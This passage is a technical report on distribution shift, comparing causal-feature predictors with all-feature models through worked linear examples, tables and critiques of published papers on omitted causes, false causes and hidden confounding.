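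Christiansen and colleagues also prove that causal coefficients keep their worst-case guarantee under unlimited shifts in the kept features even when other influences on the target are hidden. The causal coefficient for X₁ is 1, and using it gives an error of 2 however far X₁ moves, so it would beat the all-feature model's 2.75 even with X₂ missing. The error grows because least squares gives X₁ a coefficient of 1.5 when X₂ is absent. That fitted coefficient does better than the causal one only while X₁ shifts by less than 1. An analyst would have reason to distrust the 1.5 only after learning that X₂ matters, and would then add X₂ back to the model.

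### Why the omission ends the invariance

When X₂ is left out, people with the same X₁ don't have the same distribution of outcomes in every population. In training, people with X₁ = x have an average Y of 1.5x. After X₁ rises by 3 for everybody, the people with X₁ = x are those who used to have x − 3. Their average X₂ is 0.5(x − 3), so their average Y is 1.5x − 1.5, which is 1.5 lower than in training. This drop grows in proportion to the shift, so the squared error has no upper limit.

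Missing an independent cause that doesn't shift is much less serious. The relation between Y and the kept parents doesn't change, so the error stays at 1 + 0.25k however far the kept parents or the child shift. If the child shifts strongly enough, the causal predictor always does better than the model using all features.

*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) uses the graph to tell these cases apart. It calls a set of features stable if conditioning on it leaves no open path in the graph between an intervention and the target. It proves that every stable set contains every parent of the target that an intervention directly changes. A predictor that misses one of these parents therefore always loses its invariance, whether or not the missing parent is correlated with anything else.

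When the intervention acts on the kept cause X₁, their definition gives different answers depending on why X₁ and X₂ are correlated:

- If X₂ causes X₁, the set containing only X₁ is not stable. An intervention on X₁ leaves X₂ where it was, and the fitted coefficient is wrong for the new population.
- If a third variable causes both, the set is again unstable for the same reason.
- If X₁ causes X₂, the set is stable. Raising X₁ by 3 also raises X₂ by 1.5 on average, and the coefficient of 1.5 correctly predicts the combined effect. This holds only as long as nothing intervenes on X₂ itself.

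Suppose a diabetes model includes education but misses smoking. If schooling discourages smoking, a reform that keeps teenagers in school will also reduce smoking, and the model's predictions will stay accurate. If the two are related only because richer families have children who study longer and smoke less, the reform will change education alone, and the model will predict too large a fall in diabetes. Data from one population may look identical in both cases.

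Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, prove a lower limit on the worst-case damage. They consider every population in which the average of Y given its true causes is unchanged, the noise variance is at most σ², and the average square of each feature is at most σ². In the worst of these populations, the error of a linear predictor exceeds that of the true causal coefficients by at least

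$$\sigma^2 \sum_j (b_j - b_j^{causal})^2$$

For k independent missed causes of weight 0.5, the sum of squared coefficient errors is 0.25k. This equals the added error in the training population, but it is now multiplied by the largest permitted σ². For the predictor that keeps X₁ and misses X₂, the coefficients are off by 0.5 and 1, so the sum is 1.25.

A variable with variance 1 has an average square of 10 after shifting by 3. Setting σ² to 10 gives a worst-case excess of at least 12.5, and the exact worst case is 22.5. The intervention on X₁ alone gave an excess of only 3. The worst case is much larger because X₂ also moves, in the opposite direction to X₁.

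The all-feature model's worst-case error also grows in proportion to σ². Its coefficients are off by 0.5 on each parent and on the child, and its exact worst-case excess error is about 2.7σ², compared with 2.25σ² for the causal-feature predictor that misses X₂. The causal-feature predictor would have no excess error if it included both causes, so missing one of two equally strong, correlated causes removes more than four fifths of its worst-case advantage.

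### Weight, shift and correlation

A single formula covers all these cases when there is one missed cause and one kept cause correlated with it. Let the missed cause have weight β and shift by s, let the kept cause shift by t, and let their correlation be ρ. The predictor's error is

$$1 + \beta^2(1-\rho^2) + \beta^2(s-\rho t)^2$$

The second term is the cost in the training population. The third is the extra cost of the shift, and it depends on how far the missed cause moves from where the kept cause would lead one to expect it. Both terms grow with the square of the weight. For β = 1 the errors are:

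| Correlation | No shift | Only the kept cause shifts by 3 | Only the missed cause shifts by 3 | Both shift by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 10.75 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 8.48 | 10.19 | 1.28 |

For comparison, the all-feature model's error is 2.75 if the child also shifts by 3. When the two causes have a correlation of 0.9 in training, leaving one out adds only 0.19 to the error there. The missed cause remains almost redundant as long as the two keep moving together, but if the kept cause moves alone, the omission adds 7.48. Accuracy on held-out data from the training population doesn't reveal this risk, so dropping one of two highly correlated causes to simplify the model may be the most dangerous kind of omission.

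Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, reach a related result without assuming linearity. They estimate a model's error in a new population by reweighting training cases to match the new population's observed features. In their setting the omitted variables include anything in a text that the model's numerical representation doesn't capture. Their limit on how wrong the estimate can be is a product, and three of its factors concern the omitted variables:

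- how much the omitted variables would add to a prediction of the model's loss
- how much they would add to an account of which cases have become more or less common
- how closely these two contributions are correlated

If any of the three factors is zero, the reweighted estimate is right. The second factor is zero for an independent missed cause that doesn't shift, which agrees with the constant error of 1 + 0.25k. When X₁ shifts without the correlated X₂, the second factor is above zero because combinations of high X₁ and low X₂ become more common, even though the distribution of X₂ alone is unchanged. The third factor is different from ρ, which measures the correlation between the missed cause and a kept one. The limit covers only the error in the estimate, so a comparison with an all-feature model also has to include the accuracy already lost in training by omitting the cause.

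### A physical test with an incomplete feature set

Kühne and colleagues tested predictors against an opponent who sees the predictor and then chooses an intervention. In a simulated linear system, the predictor that used all the true parents had the same error however strong the interventions were. The all-variable predictor did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as they became stronger.

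They then used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. They predicted a yes-or-no outcome built from the first infrared sensor. The opponent could choose among up to 49 interventions on the two sensors at the third position, and tried to minimise the average prediction. A graph based on the device's partial documentation implied that a safe predictor should use only the three colour settings. But statistical tests rejected some independencies in that graph, and the researchers suspected an unrecorded influence such as background light. If they were right, the two sensors at the second position were also safe to use.

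The colour-only predictor had a higher error in the reference environment than predictors that also used those two sensors. But when the opponent could choose from many interventions, the predictor using all variables did worst. This matches the linear model, which predicts that omitting features that don't shift loses some accuracy but keeps the advantage under strong shifts. However, the omitted sensors were not causes of the outcome, and the opponent could not change them or the colour settings. The experiment therefore didn't include the more damaging cases, in which a missed cause shifts, or a kept cause correlated with it shifts while the missed cause does not.

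## How many false causes erase the advantage?

A single false cause can make a causal-feature predictor do worse than a model using all features. In other cases, the predictor does better until it wrongly includes every child of the target. How many false causes it can tolerate depends on which variables shift, and a linear model in which the target has four children shows both extremes. The calculations are this report's own unless a source is named.

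### Four children that all shift together

Take the earlier model with four children, each equal to Y plus its own noise. Suppose the causal-feature predictor uses all the true parents and also k of the children, which someone has mistaken for parents. Least squares gives each of these children a weight of 1/(k + 1), just as it does when the all-feature model uses every child. If the included children's means shift by δ₁, …, δₖ, the expected squared error is

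$$\frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_k)^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

Each false cause therefore adds information about Y, which lowers the first term, and may raise the second. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) derives a general formula for least-squares coefficients in linear causal models, which gives the same weights here.

If all four children shift by 2, the errors are:

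| False causes | Weight on each child | Combined weight | Error | Share of the advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.76 | 100% |

The advantage disappears completely only with four false causes, when the predictor includes every child and is therefore the all-feature model. With three, it is still slightly better, but the first two false causes remove 63% of the advantage. Later ones remove less because the children's combined weight can't exceed 1 and reaches two thirds with the first two.

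The same order holds for stronger shifts. But near the tipping point, adding a false cause can reduce error even though it shifts. With a shift of 1.2, a model using the true parents has an error of 1.00, one using all features has 1.12, and one using the parents plus one child has 0.86. This fits the earlier thresholds of about 1.4 for a single child and 1.1 for four that shift together.

### Only one child shifts

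Now suppose one child shifts by 5 and the other three don't. The predictor using the true parents has an error of 1.00 and the all-feature model has an error of 1.20, so the predictor based on the correct graph is still slightly more accurate. The effect of including a false cause depends on whether it is the child that shifts.

| False causes | Error if none of them shifts | Error if one of them is the shifting child |
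|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| 4 | – | 1.20 |

A predictor built on a graph with one wrong edge can have half the error of one built on the correct graph, or almost seven times as much. A predictor with three false causes can be the best in the table, with an error of 0.25, or do worse than the all-feature model.

The all-feature model also includes the shifting child, but gives it a weight of only one fifth because the model has three other children to use. The shift therefore adds 5²/25 = 1 to its error. The causal-feature predictor gives the shifting child a weight of one half when that child is its only false cause, so the shift adds 5²/4 = 6.25. Adding stable children to the predictor's false causes lowers its error, because they take weight away from the shifting child.

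When only one child shifts and the causal-feature predictor includes it but omits at least one stable child, the all-feature model has lower error at every shift size, whether 0, 5 or 50. One false cause of this kind is therefore enough to erase the causal-feature predictor's advantage.

If an algorithm picked one of the four children at random, three times out of four it would choose a stable child and predict better than with the correct graph. Its average error would still be 2.06, compared with 1.20 for the all-feature model, because the error is so large when it picks the child that shifts. Whether the all-feature model does better therefore depends on which variables shift as well as on the number of false causes.

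### Why the all-feature model can be safer than a slightly wrong graph

The four children might also shift by equal distances in independent random directions. The cross terms then average out, and the average harm is δ² times the sum of the squared weights on the children. That sum is 0.25 for one child and 0.16 for four. With shifts of 3, the average error is 1.00 using only the true parents, 2.75 using the parents and one child, and 1.64 using all features. One false cause is again enough to make the causal-feature predictor worse than the model using all features, even though the children shift further than in the example where the predictor could include three false causes.

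Rothenhäusler and colleagues give the same formula for independent measurement errors in the features. If each feature's measurement error has variance γ, the prediction error rises by γ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, therefore minimises the worst-case prediction error when these variances are at most γ. It favours many small coefficients over one large one.

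Image classification provides similar evidence. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe two models that distinguish dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. When the image shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the first model scores "cow" at 0.6, the second scores "camel" at 0.6, and both score "dog" at 0.4. Averaging the two models puts "dog" first, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Lin, Tan and colleagues found many such cases when they averaged a pre-trained image model with a fine-tuned version of it, and concluded that using many different unreliable features weakens the influence of each one.

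Averaging helps in that example because the two misleading features point to different wrong answers. If grass and brown fur both suggested "cow", the average would be wrong too. Likewise, when all four children in the linear model shift by 2 in the same direction, using more of them makes the predictions worse.

Credit scoring offers a real example of a feature that is easy to change. Kühne and colleagues describe how US credit scores have counted cards on which the applicant is only an authorised user. Such accounts help to predict repayment, but companies began charging applicants to add them to a stranger's well-maintained account. This raises an applicant's score without changing how they repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category.

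The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that it would drop these accounts from its next model. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting spouses, it gave them less weight instead. Removing them would have left overall accuracy statistically unchanged, but would have made predictions significantly worse for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, for whom the model has few other features to rely on.

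### Which children are safe to include?

Pfister and colleagues' central concept, the stable blanket, answers this for a known graph. It contains:

- the target's parents
- the target's children, except those that an intervention directly changes and anything downstream of them
- the other parents of the children that remain

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest average squared error among feature sets whose relation to the target stays the same in every population. The stable blanket is the whole Markov boundary when there are no interventions, and only the target's parents when interventions affect every variable except the target.

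In the four-child model, when all the children shift, the stable blanket is the parents alone, with an error of 1.00. When one child shifts, the stable blanket is the parents and the three stable children, with an error of 0.25. In each case, it is the best set that the shift can't disturb. The all-feature model can still do better when shifts are weak. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the relation between the full feature set and the target changes between populations.

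Kühne and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every population the permitted interventions can produce, not only on average. In their simulated linear system, the stable blanket's error was always lower than the parents' and just as constant. It was also lower in a nonlinear system with predictors fitted to limited data, although the errors then varied somewhat. Nastl and Hardt found that adding anti-causal features helped on real tables, as one would expect if many of those features were stable.

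The third item on the list matters because a child can become unreliable even when nothing intervenes on it directly. Suppose blood pressure equals Y plus salt intake plus noise, where salt intake and noise each have variance 1. A predictor that uses the true parents and blood pressure, but not salt intake, has a training error of 0.67. If average salt intake then rises by 3, the error becomes 1.67, because the extra salt raises blood pressure and therefore the predicted value of Y. Including salt intake as well reduces the error to 0.50, and changes in salt intake don't affect that error. Neither blood pressure nor salt intake causes diabetes, so the graph with two false causes gives a better predictor than the graph with one.

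Excluding everything downstream of a shifting child can also be too cautious. In a counterexample from Kühne and colleagues, the target Y is the result of a fair coin toss, and an intervention can change its first child in any way. The second child copies Y exactly when the first child is 0, and copies it with error rate p when the first child is 1. The second child depends on the first, so the stable blanket excludes both, which leaves it with no features. But the second child matches Y at least 1 − p of the time whatever the intervention does. With p = 0.1, a predictor using both children has a squared error of at most 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket.

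These results assume a graph without loops, an assumption that the two-way link between obesity and diabetes would violate. Most also assume that every relevant variable is recorded. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the stable blanket concept to graphs with loops and unrecorded variables, but leaves open how to find the best feature set from data.

### False causes that shifted during training

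As the comparison with anchor regression showed, least squares gives a child less weight if its mean also varied in the training data. For a target with one parent and one shifting child, each related to the target as in the linear model here, Pfister and colleagues calculate that the child's coefficient is

$$\frac{1}{2 + V}$$

where V is the variance of the shift across training environments. They also prove that, as the training interventions become stronger, the coefficients of all variables outside the stable blanket approach zero.

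The worst single mistake, using the parents plus a child that shifts by 5, gives an error of 6.75. If that child's mean had been shifted up by 2 in half of the training data and down by 2 in the other half, its weight would fall to 1/6 and the error to 1.42. With training shifts of 5 in each direction, the error would be 0.96, slightly lower than with the true parents alone.

But the all-feature model is trained on the same data. With training shifts of 2, it gives the shifting child a weight of about 0.05 and relies on the three stable children, so its error is 0.29. Varied training data makes false causes much less harmful, but it also removes most of the reason to restrict the model to causes.

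### Harmless bystanders

A false cause may also be a bystander, a feature that adds no information about the target once the other features are in the model. The mother's schooling in the diabetes example is a bystander. Including one adds only estimation error, which shrinks as the training data grow.

Wan and colleagues give the exact cost for least squares with normally distributed features. With n training cases, p features and noise variance σ², the expected error exceeds the best possible by

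$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

provided that the p features include everything relevant. Suppose there are ten true parents and σ² = 1. Adding ten bystanders raises the error by 0.14 with 100 training cases, by 0.010 with 1,000 and by 0.001 with 10,000. With 1,000 cases, it would take nearly 200 bystanders to do as much damage as missing one cause of weight 0.5.

That formula assumes the features have the same distribution in training and test. A bystander that shifts adds more prediction error, because the shift multiplies the error in its coefficient. For least squares with independent features of variance 1, a shift of δ adds δ²/(n − p − 1). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives an upper bound on the extra error of linear regression that, for large shifts, also grows with the squared shift divided by n.

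With ten parents, one bystander and 1,000 cases, a shift of 5 in the bystander adds about 0.025 to the error, while the same shift in a child that is the only false cause adds 6.25. If the bystander had a correlation of 0.9 with one of the parents and shifted while that parent did not, the added error would rise to about 0.13, because the two would be harder to tell apart in the data. Even this error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but the error from a shifting child does not.

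Bystanders raise prediction error much more for some methods than for others. Wan and colleagues compared models trained on all features with models trained only on the true Markov boundary, using 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples each. Removing the features outside the boundary reduced the typical prediction error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, but by only 4% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and 2% for the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. An all-feature model includes every bystander in the table, so bystanders usually raise its error more than they raise the error of a causal predictor that includes only a few.

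Wan and colleagues also changed the true boundary one feature at a time. For every method they reported, missing a relevant feature did more harm than adding an irrelevant one. But the target's children belong to the Markov boundary, so the added features were all irrelevant ones and never children, and the population never changed. The result therefore doesn't mean that false causes are generally less harmful than missed ones.

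### A reversed edge, followed both ways

Some causal-discovery algorithms cannot tell from the data which way certain edges point, so reversed edges are a likely mistake. Peters and Bühlmann prove that one wrong edge in a graph of p variables can cause up to 2(p − 1) wrong answers about interventions. For the 26-variable diabetes graph, that is up to 50 wrong answers. But a reversed edge changes the predictor only if it touches the target. The predictor then either misses a cause or gains a false one.

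The table shows both mistakes in the four-child model, for an independent parent of weight 1 and the one child that may shift:

| Features used | No shift | The child shifts by 5 | The parent shifts by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent read as a child | 2.00 | 2.00 | 27.00 |
| Child read as a parent | 0.50 | 6.75 | 0.50 |
| Both mistakes | 0.67 | 11.78 | 3.44 |
| All features | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

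Mistaking the parent for a child always increases the prediction error, by a very large amount if the parent shifts. Mistaking the child for a parent reduces the prediction error unless the child shifts.

The two mistakes also affect each other. When the child shifts, omitting the parent adds 1.00 to the error and including the child adds 5.75, but making both mistakes adds 10.78. This is because more of the variation in Y is left unexplained without the parent, which raises the child's weight from one half to two thirds. When the parent shifts instead, adding the child to a model that omits the parent reduces the error from 27.00 to 3.44, because the child rises with Y and so carries some of the missing information.

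## What if an important cause was never recorded?

A causal graph can be right about every recorded variable and still give a predictor that fails in a new population, because the outcome may also depend on something nobody measured. Changing the graph's arrows cannot fix this, since the data don't contain the missing information.

An unrecorded cause is missing from the all-feature model too, unlike a recorded cause left out of the causal model by mistake. The comparison therefore depends on which model has a better substitute for the unrecorded cause. The problem is most serious when that cause is a hidden confounder, such as childhood poverty in the earlier diabetes example.

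*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) points out that hidden confounding undermines two common assumptions about how populations differ. One is that only the mix of features changes, while people with the same features keep the same risk. The other is that only the frequency of the outcome changes, while people with the same outcome keep the same mix of features. Both can be false if an unrecorded confounder, such as poverty, becomes more common.

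### A proxy for the hidden cause

A small linear model shows what a substitute is worth. The figures are original calculations unless a source is named. Let U be the hidden cause, X a recorded cause, Y the target and P a proxy for U:

$$X = U + \nu, \qquad Y = X + U + \varepsilon, \qquad P = U + \eta$$

U and the three noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, U could be childhood poverty, X how early a person left school, Y the risk of diabetes and P a record of free school meals. Free school meals don't cause diabetes in this model, so X is the only recorded parent of Y.

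Half of the variance of X comes from U, so the best guess for U from X alone is X/2. The fitted coefficient of X is therefore 1.5, made up of 1 for its own effect and 0.5 for what it reveals about U. The guess for U has an error variance of 0.5 and ε adds 1, which gives a squared error of 1.5. If the mean of U rises by u, X also rises by u, but the guess for U rises by only half as much. The error becomes

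$$1.5 + \frac{u^2}{4}$$

With both X and P, the best guess for U is (X + P)/3. Its error variance is 1/3, and it falls short by only u/3 when U shifts. The error is then

$$1.33 + \frac{u^2}{9}$$

At u = 3, the error is 3.75 with X alone and 2.33 with both features. Including the proxy lowers the error at every shift of U, even though the proxy has no effect on Y.

The proxy can also become unreliable. Suppose a government gives free meals to all pupils, so P rises by d while poverty stays the same. The model with both features then overestimates U by d/3, so its error becomes 1.33 + d²/9. The error with X alone stays at 1.5, so X alone predicts better once d exceeds about 1.2.

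| What shifts | X with its true causal coefficient of 1 | Regression on X | Regression on X and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| U rises by 3, taking X and P with it | 11.00 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Only P rises by 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| Only X rises by 3 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| X and P each rise by 3, but U doesn't | 2.00 | 3.75 | 5.33 |

Predicting with the true causal coefficient gives the same error under every shift that leaves U unchanged, but by far the largest error when U shifts. This method leaves out U, whereas the regressions estimate U from X, or from X and P.

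### Telling a shift in the cause from a shift in the proxy

Zuo and Wang study a similar model, in which the target has one hidden and one recorded parent and the proxy depends on both. They prove that a shift in the hidden parent's mean can only make the proxy more valuable, while enough added noise in the proxy makes it harmful. For a model trained on undisturbed data, their condition implies that dropping the proxy improves predictions only if the added noise has a variance above 2. If the hidden parent's mean has also shifted by 3, the variance must exceed 29.

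One proposed method uses the new population's features, without any outcomes, to decide whether to keep the proxy. It fits one predictor for each candidate feature set on the pooled training data. It then learns from several training populations how summaries of the features, such as their variances and correlations, relate to each predictor's error. The same summaries, computed for the new population, determine which predictor to use there. This method did better than fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, although the gains were small in the one that predicted income from census data. The training populations must include some in which the proxy became unreliable.

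Zuo and Wang also show that no such summary is enough when two different shifts produce the same distribution of recorded features. In the second and last rows of the table above, for example, X and P each rise by 3, so the recorded features have the same distribution. Yet adding P reduces the error from 3.75 to 2.33 in one case and increases it to 5.33 in the other. Only outcomes from the new population, or outside knowledge about what changed, could show which case applies.

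Searching for an invariant feature set doesn't solve the problem either. In Zuo and Wang's example, no set of recorded features has a stable relation to the target when the hidden parent's mean varies between training populations. A method that requires invariance may then use no features and predict the overall average. In every population they consider, this is worse than using the recorded parent.

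García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, warn that such methods can also keep non-causal features or discard causal ones. Their alternative adjusts the prediction using the new population's average features:

$$\hat Y = \beta X + K(X - \mu_e)$$

Here β is the causal effect, μ_e is the mean of X in population e, and K captures the part of the hidden cause that X can predict. In the school example, β is 1 and K is 0.5. If only X shifts, the error of this prediction stays at 1.5 however large the shift, while the error of ordinary regression grows. But the method requires the hidden causes' average contribution to Y to be the same in both populations. If U's mean rises by u, the error is 1.5 + u², which is higher than that of ordinary regression.

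### Can hidden confounding explain why all features often work better?

Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue in *When Shift Happens* (first posted in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) that hidden confounding explains why models with all features often do better in new populations than models restricted to causes. They call a change in the hidden confounder's distribution a hidden confounding shift. In the school example, this happens when U's mean rises.

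Their theory measures performance by mutual information. I(A; B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about B from learning A, in bits, and it is zero if A and B are independent. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let φ be the features as the model represents them, Ŷ the prediction and E a label for the population, or environment. The researchers break down the information that predictions carry about outcomes as follows:

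$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y\mid E) - \tfrac12 I(\phi;E\mid Y) + \tfrac12 I(Y;E) + \tfrac12 I(\phi;E) - \tfrac12 I(Y;E\mid \phi) - I(\phi;Y\mid \hat Y)$$

In order, the terms are:

- conditional informativeness: how much the features reveal about the outcome within an environment
- variation: how much the features of people with the same outcome differ between environments
- label shift: how much the outcome's frequency differs between environments
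- feature shift: how much the features' distribution differs between environments
- concept shift: how much the outcomes of people with the same features differ between environments
- residual: information about the outcome that the features contain but the prediction doesn't use

This equation is correct. It averages two standard expansions of the information φ carries about Y, then subtracts the part the prediction does not use.

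However, mutual information is an incomplete measure of predictive success. The researchers acknowledge that a yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong can have the maximum score. The measure also does not reflect the main error in the school example. When U's mean rises by 3, predictions from X are too low by 1.5 on average. Adding 1.5 to every prediction would fix this but would not change the mutual information between predictions and outcomes in the new population.

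### What added proxies do

Abbavaram and colleagues call a feature informative if it is neither upstream nor downstream of the target but still helps predict the target once the other features and the environment are known. Free school meals fit this description. They state in a proposition that adding such features raises conditional informativeness, feature shift and variation, and lowers concept shift.

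The three increases follow from the rules of mutual information if the added features carry new information about both the environment and the outcome. The fall in concept shift is less certain, because the proof relies on the claim that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information. For example, the hidden confounder could have two parts, one that determines Y and one that determines P. If the two parts always agree in one population and always disagree in the other, P predicts Y perfectly in both but in opposite directions, so adding P creates concept shift where there was none.

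A synthetic experiment tested the proposition in a linear system:

$$X = 0.3U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X - 2U + \text{noise}, \qquad P_i = 0.1U + \text{noise}$$

The mean of U was −2 or 2 in the training environments and 0 or 4 in the test environments. As the number of proxies increased from 0 to 20, the squared error and concept shift fell, while conditional informativeness and feature shift rose. Estimated variation stayed at zero, although the proposition implies that it should rise. The error also fell when the researchers used a single proxy and reduced its noise, and when they used 20 hidden confounders and added a proxy for each.

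The school example gives a similar result. With m proxies as good as P, the error is

$$1 + \frac{1}{m+2} + \frac{u^2}{(m+2)^2}$$

At u = 3, 20 proxies reduce it from 3.75 to 1.06. But the synthetic experiment changed only the mean of U, not the link between U and its proxies, so it tested only shifts where proxies should help. If one policy change raised all 20 proxies together while U stayed the same, X alone would do better once the drift passed 0.74, compared with 1.2 for a single proxy.

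### An error in the simplified equation

The researchers then simplify their equation for cases in which a hidden confounder affects both the features and the target, and either all the features cause the target or the target causes all of them. They conclude that the four shift terms cancel:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y\mid E) - I(\phi;Y\mid \hat Y)$$

If this were true in general, a model would only need to learn the relationships within each environment and use them fully. The researchers take it as a reason to prefer environment-specific relationships to a single invariant one.

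The proof for features that cause the target uses two inequalities. One states that variation is at least as large as feature shift, and the other that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. When the target causes the features, both are reversed. But mutual information has a symmetry that links the two:

$$I(\phi;E\mid Y) - I(\phi;E) = I(Y;E\mid \phi) - I(Y;E)$$

The left side is variation minus feature shift, and the right side is concept shift minus label shift. Their common value is called interaction information. The first inequality requires it to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which hidden confounding does not guarantee.

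The simplified equation can be far off. Suppose U is 0 in one population and 1 in another of the same size. X equals U for three-quarters of the people in each population, and Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. Within each population X determines Y completely, so conditional informativeness is 0.81 bits, which is the value the simplified equation gives. In the pooled data, however, a quarter of the people at each value of X have Y = 1, so X alone carries no information about Y and the correct value is 0.

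The second inequality fails here. The argument for it is that conditioning on the features partly blocks the path from the environment to the outcome. But the hidden confounder also affects the outcome directly, and blocking one path does not guarantee that the overall dependence weakens.

### Impossible estimates of concept shift

The researchers also estimated the shift terms on eight real tabular datasets with yes-or-no targets, including hospital readmission, food stamps and diabetes. Concept shift cannot exceed 1 bit on these datasets, because learning the environment cannot remove more uncertainty than a yes-or-no outcome has. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The eighth is 0.37, for ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring system.

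The estimates also violate the symmetry that links the four shift terms. Variation minus feature shift should equal concept shift minus label shift, but for hospital readmission the first difference is 0.01 and the second is 1.96. This may be because the estimation method was developed for continuous variables but was used here on categories such as a diagnosis or a region. Repeating the estimates on ten random subsets gave very similar values, but repetition cannot reveal an error that affects every subset equally.

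Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounding caused the shifts. The researchers treat finding all four kinds of shift as a sign of hidden confounding, but the earlier linear model with one child can produce all four without a hidden variable. A shift in the parents changes the features and the frequency of the outcome, and a shift in the child changes the relation between features and outcome. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. Its suggestions, which included state policies that affect both household income and the use of food stamps, are plausible but are not measured evidence of confounding.

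The available evidence on the 2026 version shows no correction of either problem. The conference slides by Abbavaram and colleagues repeat both inequalities and the simplified equation but omit the concept-shift estimates. The code for the conference version, which gautam0707 posted on GitHub, still includes a script to produce those estimates. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, the published paper keeps the simplified result and does not discuss estimation error in depth. A follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), also starts from the simplified equation.

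The case for proxies does not depend on that equation. The school example and the synthetic experiment both show that a proxy can reduce error when a hidden cause shifts, and the full six-term equation is still valid. But the case lacks a proof that environment-specific learning is always the right response, and it lacks sound evidence of how much hidden confounding these datasets contain.

### No margin for mistakes in the graph

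Hidden confounding can use up the tolerance before the graph contains any mistakes. Suppose the school example also has a child of the target, C = Y + noise, whose mean shifts by δ. The all-feature model uses X, P and C, and its error is

$$0.57 + \frac{(u - 4\delta)^2}{49}$$

The causal-feature predictor uses X, the only recorded parent, so its error is still 1.5 + u²/4. The tolerance below is the all-feature model's error minus the causal-feature predictor's error, so it accounts for the rise in error from using X.

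| Shift of U | Shift of the child | Error with X alone | Error with all features | Tolerance | Tolerance if U were recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.57 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.76 | −2.99 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.50 | 3.51 | 2.01 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 2.22 | −1.53 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −3 | 3.75 | 5.16 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

If the unrecorded cause U doesn't shift, the causal-feature predictor, which uses X alone, does better than the all-features model once the child shifts by about 1.7. If U shifts by 3 and the child is equally likely to shift in either direction, the child must shift by about 3.0 before the causal-feature predictor has the lower average error. When both shift by 3, the average tolerance is −0.06, so the causal-feature predictor does slightly worse than the all-features model even with a perfect graph. If U had been recorded, the tolerance would have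 been 1.75, as in the earlier model with one child.

A mistake in the graph can reduce prediction error in this situation. P still predicts Y after accounting for X, so a causal-discovery algorithm that assumes there are no hidden confounders may wrongly conclude that P causes Y. If U shifts by 3, including this false cause reduces the causal-feature predictor's error by 1.42, from 3.75 to 2.33. This is below the all-feature model's average error of 3.69 when the child also shifts by 3.

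## How accurate must the selected features be, and how accurate are they in practice?

Choosing the right features can improve predictions even when the population stays the same, because a model with fewer features has fewer weights to estimate from the same data. Wan and colleagues measured how large this benefit is and how quickly it shrinks with selection errors when the population doesn't change. They treated the target's Markov boundary, which includes its children as well as its parents, as the correct set of features.

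### The value of the right features

The 3,450 simulated tables came from random causal graphs and had 40 to 1,000 features. Some equations were linear with normal noise, while others were nonlinear or had noise whose level varied. For each table, Wan and colleagues trained six prediction methods twice, once on all the features and once on only those in the true boundary.

| Method | Median reduction in error from using the true boundary |
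|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They take an entire new table as input and predict without further fitting. They have no built-in step for discarding columns, whereas the lasso and XGBoost do much of their own feature selection and so gain little from being given the right features.

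For every method, the benefit was small below 200 features and largest in wide tables with many redundant columns. The share of redundant columns and the choice of method each explained about 22% of the variation in the benefit, while the type of equation explained about 1%.

The earlier formula for estimation error in least squares, σ²p/(n − p − 1), shows why width matters so much. If k of the F recorded features belong to the boundary, using all of them instead of only the boundary adds

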